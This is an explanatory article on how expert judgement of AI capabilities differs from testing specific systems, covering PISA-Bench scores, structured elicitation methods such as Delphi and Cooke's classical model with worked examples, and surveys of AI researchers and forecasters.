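# Expert judgement of what AI can do, compared with testing particular AI systems

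## What is the difference between judging AI in general and testing one system?

People can find out what artificial intelligence (AI) can do in two main ways. They can ask experts, usually computer scientists, what AI systems in general can do now or will soon be able to do. Or they can give one particular system tasks and score the results. International bodies have used expert judgement to help governments plan for changes in education and work, while AI companies and independent evaluators test individual systems, often before release. The two methods sometimes give different answers about what looks like the same task, often because the experts and the testers were answering different questions.

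### Three claims about one exam question

Take a science question from PISA, the test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for 15-year-olds in more than eighty countries. The question comes with a diagram, and nobody can answer it without reading the diagram. Someone who claims that "AI can answer this" could mean any of the following:

- *The rate claim:* a named model, set up in a stated way, answers questions like this one correctly at a certain rate.
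- *The existence claim:* some AI system that exists today can answer it.
- *The feasibility claim:* a competent team could build a system that answers it from techniques that already exist, whether or not anyone has done so.

The existence claim and the feasibility claim are both general capability claims, because neither names a system.

Testing is the natural evidence for a rate claim. For *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) collected 122 PISA questions that need an image. They gave each model the instruction, question and image, and used another language model to compare its free-form answer with the reference solution. On the English questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71.0% right and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, got 30.6%. Each figure has a margin of 4.1 points either way, which is about one standard error for a sample of this size. These models are old now, but their scores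 still show how narrow a rate claim is. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 69.4% in English and 58.2% on the same questions in German. A rate over a whole set also doesn't show how reliably a model solves any particular question. A model that always solves the same 71% of the questions gets the same score as a model with a 71% chance on every question, and only repeated attempts would distinguish the two.

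The existence claim needs much less evidence, since one verified success is enough. To verify a success, the checker has to rule out help from a person, an answer memorised from the training data, and luck. In *Position*, a paper on what test scores measure, Jo and Wilson (2026) describe a family of statistical models from educational testing that include one probability for a lucky guess and another for a slip, which is a wrong answer from someone who has the skill. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so a careful checker would want a few repeats or a written explanation.

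One system's failure at a task does not show that AI in general cannot do it. LLaVA-1.5-7B missed about seven in ten illustrated exam questions, but an evaluator who tested only that model and concluded that AI could not handle such questions would have been wrong, because GPT-4o could already answer most of them. Even within one family of models, one model's failure is a poor guide to what the others can do. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.6% in English, no better than the 7-billion version at 52.4%, but the 72-billion version came close to GPT-4o.

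A little notation makes the logic exact. Write *p(s, t)* for the probability that system *s* gets task *t* right.

- A rate claim gives the value of *p* for one system.
- The existence claim holds if at least one existing system has *p(s, t)* ≥ *q*, where *q* is whatever standard of success the speaker has in mind.
- The feasibility claim has the same form, but it ranges over every system that people could build with known techniques.

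If an existing system can do a task, the task is feasible for AI, but a task can be feasible even if no existing system can do it. Showing that no existing system can do a task is much harder than showing that one can, because it means ruling out every existing system in every reasonable configuration. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that even one system cannot do a task, because performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt.

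People still claim that AI in general cannot do certain things, often with good reason. Bengio and colleagues list tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do as of February 2026, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and doing useful housework with a robot. Each item summarises many failures and no known success, and a single verified success would disprove it.

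One success shows little more than that *p* is above zero, and the standard *q* depends on how the system will be used. Suppose a system solves the diagram question once in ten tries. That may be good enough for a researcher who can check each answer and throw away the nine bad ones, but the system is no use to a school that wants an answer key without checking it.

The feasibility claim depends most on expert judgement, because nobody can test a system that has not been built. A chapter by Baret, Révai and colleagues in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reproduces the instructions that the OECD gave its experts. An early version asked them to picture a development team with one year and USD 1 million to build and refine a system using current techniques. A later version asked them to sketch a hypothetical system themselves, using existing techniques and requiring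 no research into new ones. Experts have to reason from results on similar tasks and from their sense of what a year of engineering usually achieves, and two competent experts can weigh that evidence differently. A verified success by any existing system would settle their disagreement, but a failure would do little to settle it, because the failed system did not have the year of tailored work that the question allows for.

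### The terms

An AI *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* combines one or more models with other components so that people can use it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do much better with a good scaffold than without one, so a *specific system* means a named model together with its tools, instructions and settings. *Direct evaluation* means running a specific system on tasks and scoring the results. A *benchmark*, such as PISA-Bench, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems.

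*Capability* is harder to pin down. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Jo and Wilson go further and argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, even though people usually present it as a direct measurement. They write the score on question *i* as

*φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ*

Here *θᵢ* is the capability the evaluator wants to measure. The terms *s*, *r* and *g* are shifts caused by the phrasing of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context, and *εᵢ* is random noise. Designers of tests for people usually assume that everything apart from *θ* is noise, which averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that the shifts are systematic in AI models, so adding more questions does not remove them. A claim about how often a model does something is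 therefore incomplete if it omits the setup.

*Present capability* covers what existing systems can do on a given date, and *future capability* covers what later systems will do, including systems that depend on unfinished research. The feasibility claim has elements of both, since it concerns a system that does not yet exist but would use existing techniques. An expert who is told to allow a year of development is judging present techniques, but nobody can check that judgement for a year.

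The word *elicitation* has two unrelated uses in this field. *Expert elicitation* means collecting judgements from people with relevant knowledge, often as probabilities. It is called *structured elicitation* when the organisers follow a written protocol for choosing the experts, asking the questions, giving feedback and combining the answers. *Capability elicitation* means drawing out the best performance a model can give, through better prompts, tools or further training. Letting a model use more computing power while it answers can also raise its scores considerably. An interviewer wants an expert's honest belief, including any doubt, and would distort it by pushing for a bolder answer. An evaluator looking for a model's limits has to push for its best performance, because failures after a half-hearted attempt are not evidence of those limits.

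### Who needs which answer

Policy makers mostly need the general answer. The OECD project started from the idea that governments could use a small set of AI measures that non-experts can read, like the figures for economic growth, inflation or unemployment. According to Baret and colleagues, the project turned to expert judgement first because benchmarks often cover narrow tasks, miss skills that matter for people, and do not always allow a comparison with human performance. *From PISA to AI*, a post introducing the OECD's later work, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. A minister who reads that score still does not know what sorts of human abilities AI can replicate.

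The other reason is that some decisions have to last longer than any current model. A child who starts school in 2026 will finish in the late 2030s, when no model on sale today is likely to matter. *What should teachers teach and students learn*, a paper on school curricula, urges policy makers to "project into the future" and ask whether some competencies will become obsolete. Laws and risk plans are also meant to outlast any product, and they have to be written before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Test results for current models help with that choice, but people still have to judge what the results imply about the next models.

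Developers and evaluators usually have to make a decision about one product. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. None of those companies could have learned from a panel's opinion about AI in general whether its own model needed the safeguards. Buyers also need results for a particular system. A German publisher that wants a system to solve illustrated science questions needs to know that system's success rate on German questions, because the English figure could be as far off as Qwen's, which dropped by eleven points.

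### Why experts and tests disagree

Expert judgement depends partly on test results. The OECD classes expert surveys as *indirect* measures of AI because they ultimately rely on direct ones, and Baret and colleagues found that their experts tended to rely on test results they already knew. So when an expert disagrees with a new test, the expert may be relying on an older test or a test of something else. This can happen in four ways, only one of which involves a mistake.

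An expert judging AI in general and someone testing it may have different systems in mind. The tester examines one particular system, while the expert may be thinking of the best system anywhere or of a machine nobody has built. Experts can also differ among themselves about what they are rating. When the OECD asked experts about adult numeracy questions, some rated narrow systems built for one type of question, others rated a single system for the whole test, and the group split into two camps. Published ratings can also hide differences between systems. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD rated language models highest on its language scale, at level 3 of 5, but only at level 1 for problem solving, where older rule-based systems reached level 2. The leader on creativity was AlphaZero, a game-playing system. The top ratings taken together therefore did not describe any system that existed.

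Expert ratings can be out of date by the time they are published, because AI changes quickly. The OECD (2025) finalised those ratings in November 2024 and released them the following June. They did not cover the newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and do much better on hard mathematics and science. A test from the month of publication could therefore contradict the ratings without showing that the raters were wrong. A feasibility question that allows one year can also lead experts to judge AI at different dates. In a later round of the numeracy exercise, the expert with the lowest ratings had judged the systems available then, but he agreed with his more optimistic colleagues that AI would probably pass within a year.

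Experts and testers can reach different conclusions because they use different standards of success. Bengio and colleagues cite software evaluations in which the most capable systems succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. Both figures describe the same generation of systems, so an expert using the stricter standard and a tester using the looser one can give task lengths that differ by a factor of five and both be right. The level descriptions in the OECD (2025) indicators cover what AI systems do "accurately and consistently", which is a much stricter standard than solving one case. Similarly, most experts in early 2026 agreed that AI could not write text free of false statements with very high reliability. That is consistent with chatbots often writing accurate paragraphs, because the experts'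 claim was about reliability.

Experts and testers can both make mistakes. Baret and colleagues suggest that specialists in language processing may not know the latest advances in computer vision and so underrate AI on questions with images. No single expert can follow the thousands of available test results. A model's test score may be too high because it saw the questions during training, or too low because the evaluator prompted it badly. The test material can also be faulty. Native speakers found errors in 14% of the 50 German translations they checked in PISA-Bench, so translation problems may account for part of Qwen's lower German score.

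Even when both sides have agreed on the system, the date and the standard, one mismatch between an expert's answer and a test result rarely shows who was wrong. Experts often answer in probabilities, and an expert who gives a system a 70% chance of getting a question right has not made an error if the system fails. Organisers have to compare many such answers with many outcomes to see whether things an expert rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called *calibration*.

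## How do structured methods collect and combine expert judgement?

Experts often disagree, but the people who consult them usually need one estimate. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement. The experts in that study gave very different answers, which raised the question of how to check and combine them. Organisers can now choose between several written protocols, which differ mainly in whether experts can influence each other and whether every answer is weighted equally.

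### Six protocols

Baret and colleagues distinguish two ways of reaching a single estimate. In *behavioural aggregation*, the experts talk until they agree. In *mathematical aggregation*, they answer separately and the organisers average their answers by a rule. Several protocols use both.

| Protocol | Who sees whose answers | When experts revise | How one number results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot survey | Nobody sees anyone else's | Never | Organisers average all answers equally |
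| Delphi | Everyone sees an anonymous summary | After each round | Organisers average the last round equally |
| Nominal group technique | Experts talk face to face, but their estimates stay anonymous | Once, after the discussion | Organisers average the second estimates equally |
| Sheffield method (SHELF) | Experts share their views in a meeting | During the meeting | The group agrees on an answer |
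| Classical model | Experts normally answer alone | Normally never | Organisers give more weight to experts who did well on seed questions |
| IDEA | Experts discuss everyone's first estimates | Once, in private, after the discussion | Organisers average the second estimates, often with weights from seed questions |

Suppose the organisers want to know what percentage of a new set of exam questions the best AI system will answer correctly at the end of the year. With a one-shot survey, they can ask hundreds of people cheaply. But the experts cannot tell each other about relevant results they have seen, and nobody finds out if half the panel assumed that the system could search the web.

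Delphi lets experts share some of that information. In *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, Khan and Prithula trace the method to Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, where military planners had little data on the questions that worried them. Each expert first answers alone. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers are close enough or stop changing. The summary is anonymous, so a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without knowing it. The OECD used a modified version, with an online discussion after the first round.

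The nominal group technique and IDEA both allow open discussion but keep the final estimate private. In IDEA, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", experts first make their own estimates, then meet with a facilitator, usually online, and then estimate again on their own. The meeting is mainly meant to ensure that everyone understands the question in the same way, so the experts don't have to agree.

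Under the Sheffield method, the experts try to agree. Much depends on the facilitator, who has to cover every issue, draw out quiet members and keep personal opinions out of the discussion. A good discussion lets experts defer to whoever knows most about each point, which a simple average doesn't allow. But if the discussion goes badly, the group may become more extreme or more confident than its members were at the start, or members may keep their doubts to themselves. Baret and colleagues recommend discussion for small, mixed panels with complicated questions, and mathematical averaging when there are many experts or questions.

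### Do Delphi rounds improve accuracy or only agreement?

Answers in a Delphi study can move closer together from one round to the next, as the organisers hope, without becoming more accurate. Suppose five experts predict that the best system will get 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80% of the exam questions right, and the true figure is 75%. The facilitator reports the median of 30%, and in the next round the experts say 20, 25, 30, 35 and 50%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 70 points to 30, but the average has dropped from 36% to 32%, further from the true figure.

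If the expert who said 80% had explained that she had seen a new system's results, the others would have had a reason to move their estimates towards hers, and the result might have been different. From the median alone, experts learn only how unusual their answers are, so those who change their answers most may be those least willing to stand out.

According to Khan and Prithula, early experiments showed that Delphi made expert judgements more stable and consistent than unstructured discussion did. But stable, consistent judgements can still be wrong. The usual rules for stopping the rounds are also based on agreement rather than accuracy. Khan and Prithula, whose panellists were language models, measure how similarly the panellists rank the items and how close their scores are. To find out whether the rounds improved accuracy, organisers would have to include some questions with known answers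 and compare the errors before and after.

### How Cooke's classical model scores experts

Roger Cooke's *classical model* builds such questions into the study. Each expert answers the target questions, which are the ones the organisers care about, and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For every question the expert gives three numbers:

- *The 5th percentile:* a value so low that the expert sees only a 5% chance of the truth being below it.
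- *The 50th percentile, or median:* the truth is equally likely to be above or below it.
- *The 95th percentile:* a value with only a 5% chance of the truth being above it.

If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, the true value should fall between her 5th and 95th percentiles nine times out of ten. Colson and Cooke calculate that a perfectly calibrated expert who answers ten seed questions would still have three or more true values fall outside her ranges 7% of the time, by chance. The figure is about 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more.

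The full calibration score follows the same idea but also takes account of where each true value falls. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Write these expected shares as *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and write *s* for the shares that the organisers observe over *N* seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formulas:

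*D(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)*

*calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × D(s, p))*

*D* measures how far the observed shares diverge from the expected ones, and is zero when they match. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. When *N* is large, 2*N* × *D* has roughly the same distribution for a perfectly calibrated expert. So the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would diverge at least this much by chance. TU Delft's course page *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores* writes it as one minus the chi-squared cumulative distribution at 2*N* × *D*, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

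Take an expert with ten seed questions. One true value falls below her 5th percentile, four fall between that and her median, four between her median and her 95th percentile, and one above. Her observed shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so

*D* = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444.

Multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives 0.89. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that about 83% of the time, so her calibration is 0.83. No expert can score higher on ten questions, because the number of questions that fall into each interval must be a whole number. A perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 questions.

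An overconfident expert's ranges might contain only two of the ten true values, with four values falling below his ranges and four above. His shares are then (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), *D* rises to 1.363, 2*N* × *D* is 27.3, and his calibration is about 0.000005.

Someone could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores *information*. For each question the analyst sets an overall range, which covers all the experts' percentiles and, for a seed question, the true value, plus 10% at each end. For a percentage, the range can simply be 0 to 100. If *rₖ* is the fraction of the range that an expert's *k*th interval takes up, then

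*information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)*.

On a scale of 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. A wide range can also score high. Hanea and Nane show that 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, because this expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off. Experts below the cut-off get no weight. Here are the two experts from the example, together with a third, with information scores chosen for illustration and a cut-off of zero:

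| Expert | Observed shares | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.457 | 51% |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.445 | 49% |
| C | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.000005 | 1.14 | 0.000006 | less than 0.001% |

Expert C's narrow ranges don't help him, because calibration varies by many orders of magnitude between experts, while information usually varies by a factor of about three. Expert B has lower calibration than A, but B's higher information makes up for it.

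B may not deserve the lower calibration score. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with these shares who gave the same 5th and 95th percentiles on every question. They differed only in four medians, where the lower-scoring expert had named the true value exactly. The formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower half, so these four answers cut that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that a gap of this size means little, and add that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with ten questions, but the gap still affects the experts' weights.

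The organisers usually set the cut-off by trying each expert's calibration score in turn and keeping the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves very few experts. Colson and Cooke found that, in 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, one version of the weights relied on a single expert in 13 studies and another version in 15.

A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes of North America shows how much the weighting of experts can matter. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions on subjects like fish catches, and official reports later supplied the true values. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about 0.000000001 to 0.45, and only two of them received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.044 when all the experts were weighted equally. Both methods gave similar median estimates of the damage,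 but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

### What does it mean to average experts?

In the classical model, the organisers turn each expert's three percentiles into a full probability distribution and then average the distributions. The median of the combined distribution is the single estimate, and its 5th and 95th percentiles show the uncertainty. Averaging the percentiles themselves can give a very different result. Suppose one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 and another answers 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the percentiles gives a 90% range from 22.5 to 42.5, most of which both experts thought unlikely. Averaging the distributions, on a scale of 0 to 100, gives a range from about 6 to 59, which reflects the experts' disagreement.

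Averaging experts' distributions gives a wider range than averaging their percentiles, and the wider range is usually better calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that averaging percentiles gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. An equal-weight average of the distributions scored that low in only one, the Great Lakes study.

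Organisers often ask experts for a single probability, such as the chance that some AI system will pass a given test by next year. They commonly combine the answers with the mean, the median or the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, they convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the *n* experts' odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back to a probability.

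| Five experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 90% | 30% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 90% | 30% | 20% | 14% |

In the second row, one expert's estimate has dropped from 2% ("very unlikely") to 0.1% ("almost impossible"). The mean barely changes and the median stays the same, but the geometric mean of odds drops by nine points because that expert's odds have fallen by a factor of about twenty. If one expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean of odds is zero whatever the others say.

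This sensitivity is useful if experts give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence, but dangerous if they are overconfident, as most experts in the classical model's studies were. The median is less affected by one extreme answer, but it ignores how confident a dissenter is, even when she is right. The mean is between the two in sensitivity, and a single answer of 90% can pull it well above what most of the panel thinks.

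All three rules can hide disagreement among experts. If three experts say 5% and three say 90%, the mean and median are both 47.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 41%, but none of the experts believes anything close to these numbers. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) discusses when it makes sense to combine experts' judgements. Baret and colleagues suggest giving decision makers two or three estimates when a panel has distinct schools of thought. That would have suited the OECD's numeracy raters, who disagreed because they had different kinds of system in mind.

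### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. In the 33 studies, roughly 320 established specialists answered questions about their own fields. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of them had a calibration score above 0.05 and that about a third scored below 0.0001.

Individual errors partly cancel out in an average, so the case for weighting experts by performance is weaker than it may look. When overconfident experts give narrow ranges around different values, the combined range is wide and usually contains the truth. Performance weights therefore have to improve on an average that is already much better than the individual judgements in it.

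On the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. This test favours performance weights, because the organisers chose them for how well they worked on those same questions. A fair test would use the target questions, but their true answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore hold back some seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and score the result on the questions they held back.

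Early tests of this kind gave conflicting results. Robert Clemen held back one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used a similar method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that holding back one question at a time is an unfair test of performance weights, because removing any question shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, one always giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one of the tails gives the person who favours heads four times the other's weight and raises the combined forecast for heads to 68%. The test then scores this forecast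 on the removed tail, which the forecast gave only a 32% chance.

Colson and Cooke's 2017 study avoided this problem by holding back larger groups of questions. When they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand. The typical advantage was a factor of 1.44, well below the 3.36 on the questions that set the weights. In one study, on San Diego, equal weights had the better score at every split.

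On the new questions, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since calibration scores can vary ten-thousandfold within a panel. However, their index uses the same product of calibration and informativeness that the classical model uses to set its weights, and Cooke created the model. A reader who cares more about avoiding surprises than about narrow ranges could still choose equal weights.

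A test by Eggstaff and colleagues partly answers that worry, because it includes a measure that the model is not designed to maximise. They tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 earlier studies, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions favour performance weights, but they reuse the same questions many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

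Performance weights also seem to help most when the panel includes a very well-calibrated expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, the advantage on new questions rose with the best expert's calibration but had no clear relation to the number of experts or seed questions.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who later helped to write the OECD chapter by Baret and colleagues, objected in 2015 that valid weights are hard to obtain and that experts may resent being tested and then ignored. Hanea and Nane reply that experts given no weight still contribute, because their answers help to set the range for each question, and that removing them altogether can make the combined forecast worse. This may not satisfy experts who spent two days on the exercise and whose answers counted for almost nothing.

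Organisers still need to test experts on questions with known answers, because reputation does not reliably predict performance on them. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publication records but not performance on these questions. Weighting experts by citations also sometimes produced badly calibrated combined judgements.

More recent work suggests that the choice of expert may matter less than this debate implies. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) compared 6,761 expert forecasts with the true values and found that scores varied more between questions than between experts. Combinations of forecasts based on a different scoring rule also performed competitively with the classical model.

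### Why good seed questions are scarce in AI

Performance weights depend on the quality of the seed questions. Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people, and their scores do not predict how they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions on the same subject and in the same format as the target questions, with answers that will become public soon after the experts respond, for example in a forthcoming World Health Organization report on vaccination. They also accept unpublished past results and, as a last resort, past results from a neighbouring subject. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane want at least 15 for a typical workshop.

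For AI, the obvious way to test experts' judgement is to ask them to predict a benchmark score that a developer or evaluator will publish within a few weeks. Organisers need advance notice of such results or access to unpublished ones. Each question works only once, because experts may already know the score after publication.

Old questions also become less useful as the technology changes. An expert who judged chatbots accurately before "reasoning" models appeared might have been badly wrong about the new models' mathematics scores a few months later, so a good record from one year is weak evidence about the next. Once the best systems score close to 100% on a benchmark, almost any informed expert can predict the next score, so questions about that benchmark no longer separate good judges from bad ones. Questions about fish catches or salmonella can stay useful for longer because those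 subjects change more slowly.

AI results also tend to be correlated, while Cooke's formula assumes that the seed questions are independent. Suppose all ten seed questions ask about the scores of one forthcoming model, and it turns out much better than anyone expected. All ten scores could be above an expert's 95th percentiles. The formula would treat this as ten separate failures and give her a calibration score below one in a trillion, although she had made a single mistake about the model. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking about different developers, skills and dates, but this requires even more material.

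The gap between seed and target questions is widest for risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and argue that a benchmark can indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well may therefore be no better than others at estimating how many more cyberattacks will succeed. Jackson and colleagues also note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and that few people know both AI and the field at risk.

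The classical model works with quantities, but people often want a yes-or-no answer about AI, such as whether any existing system can solve a particular exam question. Cooke proposed a version for such questions, but it needs many more seed questions and is not included in the model's standard software. Organisers can sometimes ask for a percentage instead, such as the share of similar exam questions that a named system will solve. They can score the answers, but the question is then about one system rather than AI in general.

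## Who should be asked, and how should the question be worded?

Seed questions can show which experts on a panel to trust, but the organisers must first choose the panel and write the questions, and those choices can matter more than any weighting of the experts. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Those asked about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2042, and those asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2098, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

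### What each kind of expert knows

Someone judging AI needs to know what the technology can do, what the work requires and how quickly both are changing, and few people know all three well.

| Group | What they know | What may mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How the systems work, and whether engineers could fix a failure with known methods | They may know little about the work that AI would do, or about AI outside their own subfield |
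| Specialists in the field of use | What good work looks like, and which mistakes matter | They may have tried only one product, and their own jobs may be at stake |
| Staff of AI companies | Unpublished results and plans | Their pay and reputation depend on the technology's success |
| Superforecasters | How to turn mixed evidence into probabilities | They may know little about AI, and may rely on past rates of change when progress speeds up |

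Specialists are most useful when they can look at finished work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. AI researchers could not easily have replaced these workers, because someone who doesn't know the insurance business may not notice what is wrong with an insurance letter. But the workers judged only whether the output was good enough. The paper also forecasts success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030 by extending the trend, and knowledge of insurance doesn't help anyone judge whether that trend will last.

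Staff of AI companies have the opposite advantage, since they may use a model for months before outsiders see it, but what they know is hard to separate from what they hope. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than most outside experts expect. Inside information could explain the gap, but so could the need to raise money. The forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right, but the forecasters' past accuracy helps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while AI experts had been too pessimistic and superforecasters even more so.

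The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) makes it possible to compare several of these groups on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has run the panel since June 2025 and surveys it monthly. When the institute presented the first results in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts:

- 76 computer scientists, including 41 professors
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
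- 68 economists, including 54 professors
- 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks

The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

The four groups of experts gave surprisingly similar forecasts. The institute compared the groups in pairs on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress than another. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not consistently more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were not consistently more optimistic. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but tended to expect less progress where they differed.

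Forecasts differed much more between individual experts than between professions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's uncertainty. If an organiser consults only three experts, the result therefore depends heavily on which three. A larger panel solves that problem but does not reduce the uncertainty that all its members share.

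Organisers still need to consider what people do for a living. LEAP mostly asks its panellists to forecast AI's progress and its effects on society, and no profession has an obvious advantage at that. An economist and a computer scientist may agree about the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030, but neither would be a good judge of an AI system's X-ray reports. The comparison also included only 20 panellists from the five leading companies, so it could easily miss an effect of inside knowledge.

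### Who ends up in the sample

AI Impacts surveys far more people than LEAP does, but only AI researchers. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* called the 2023 survey the largest of its kind. The latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 but are based on answers from December 2024.

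For that survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 2,052 people replied, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

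Inviting everyone on a list of authors prevents the organisers from picking people whose views they like, but the list itself leaves people out. The leading AI companies now publish less at these conferences, so their researchers are probably under-represented. AI Impacts also expanded its list, from authors at two conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to authors at six venues in 2023. The forecasts changed most between those two surveys, and some of that change may be due to surveying a somewhat different population.

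The other nine out of ten researchers may also think differently from those who replied. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 results, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how much this could matter. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI. Christiano asked what would follow if researchers who worry about such risks were three times as likely to answer. If *o* is the share of respondents who are worried and *k* is how many times as likely they are to reply, the true share is

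*x = o / (k − (k − 1) × o)*.

With *o* = 0.4 and *k* = 3, *x* is 18%, close to Christiano's round figure of 20%. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, and the same value of *k* would reduce that share to 26%.

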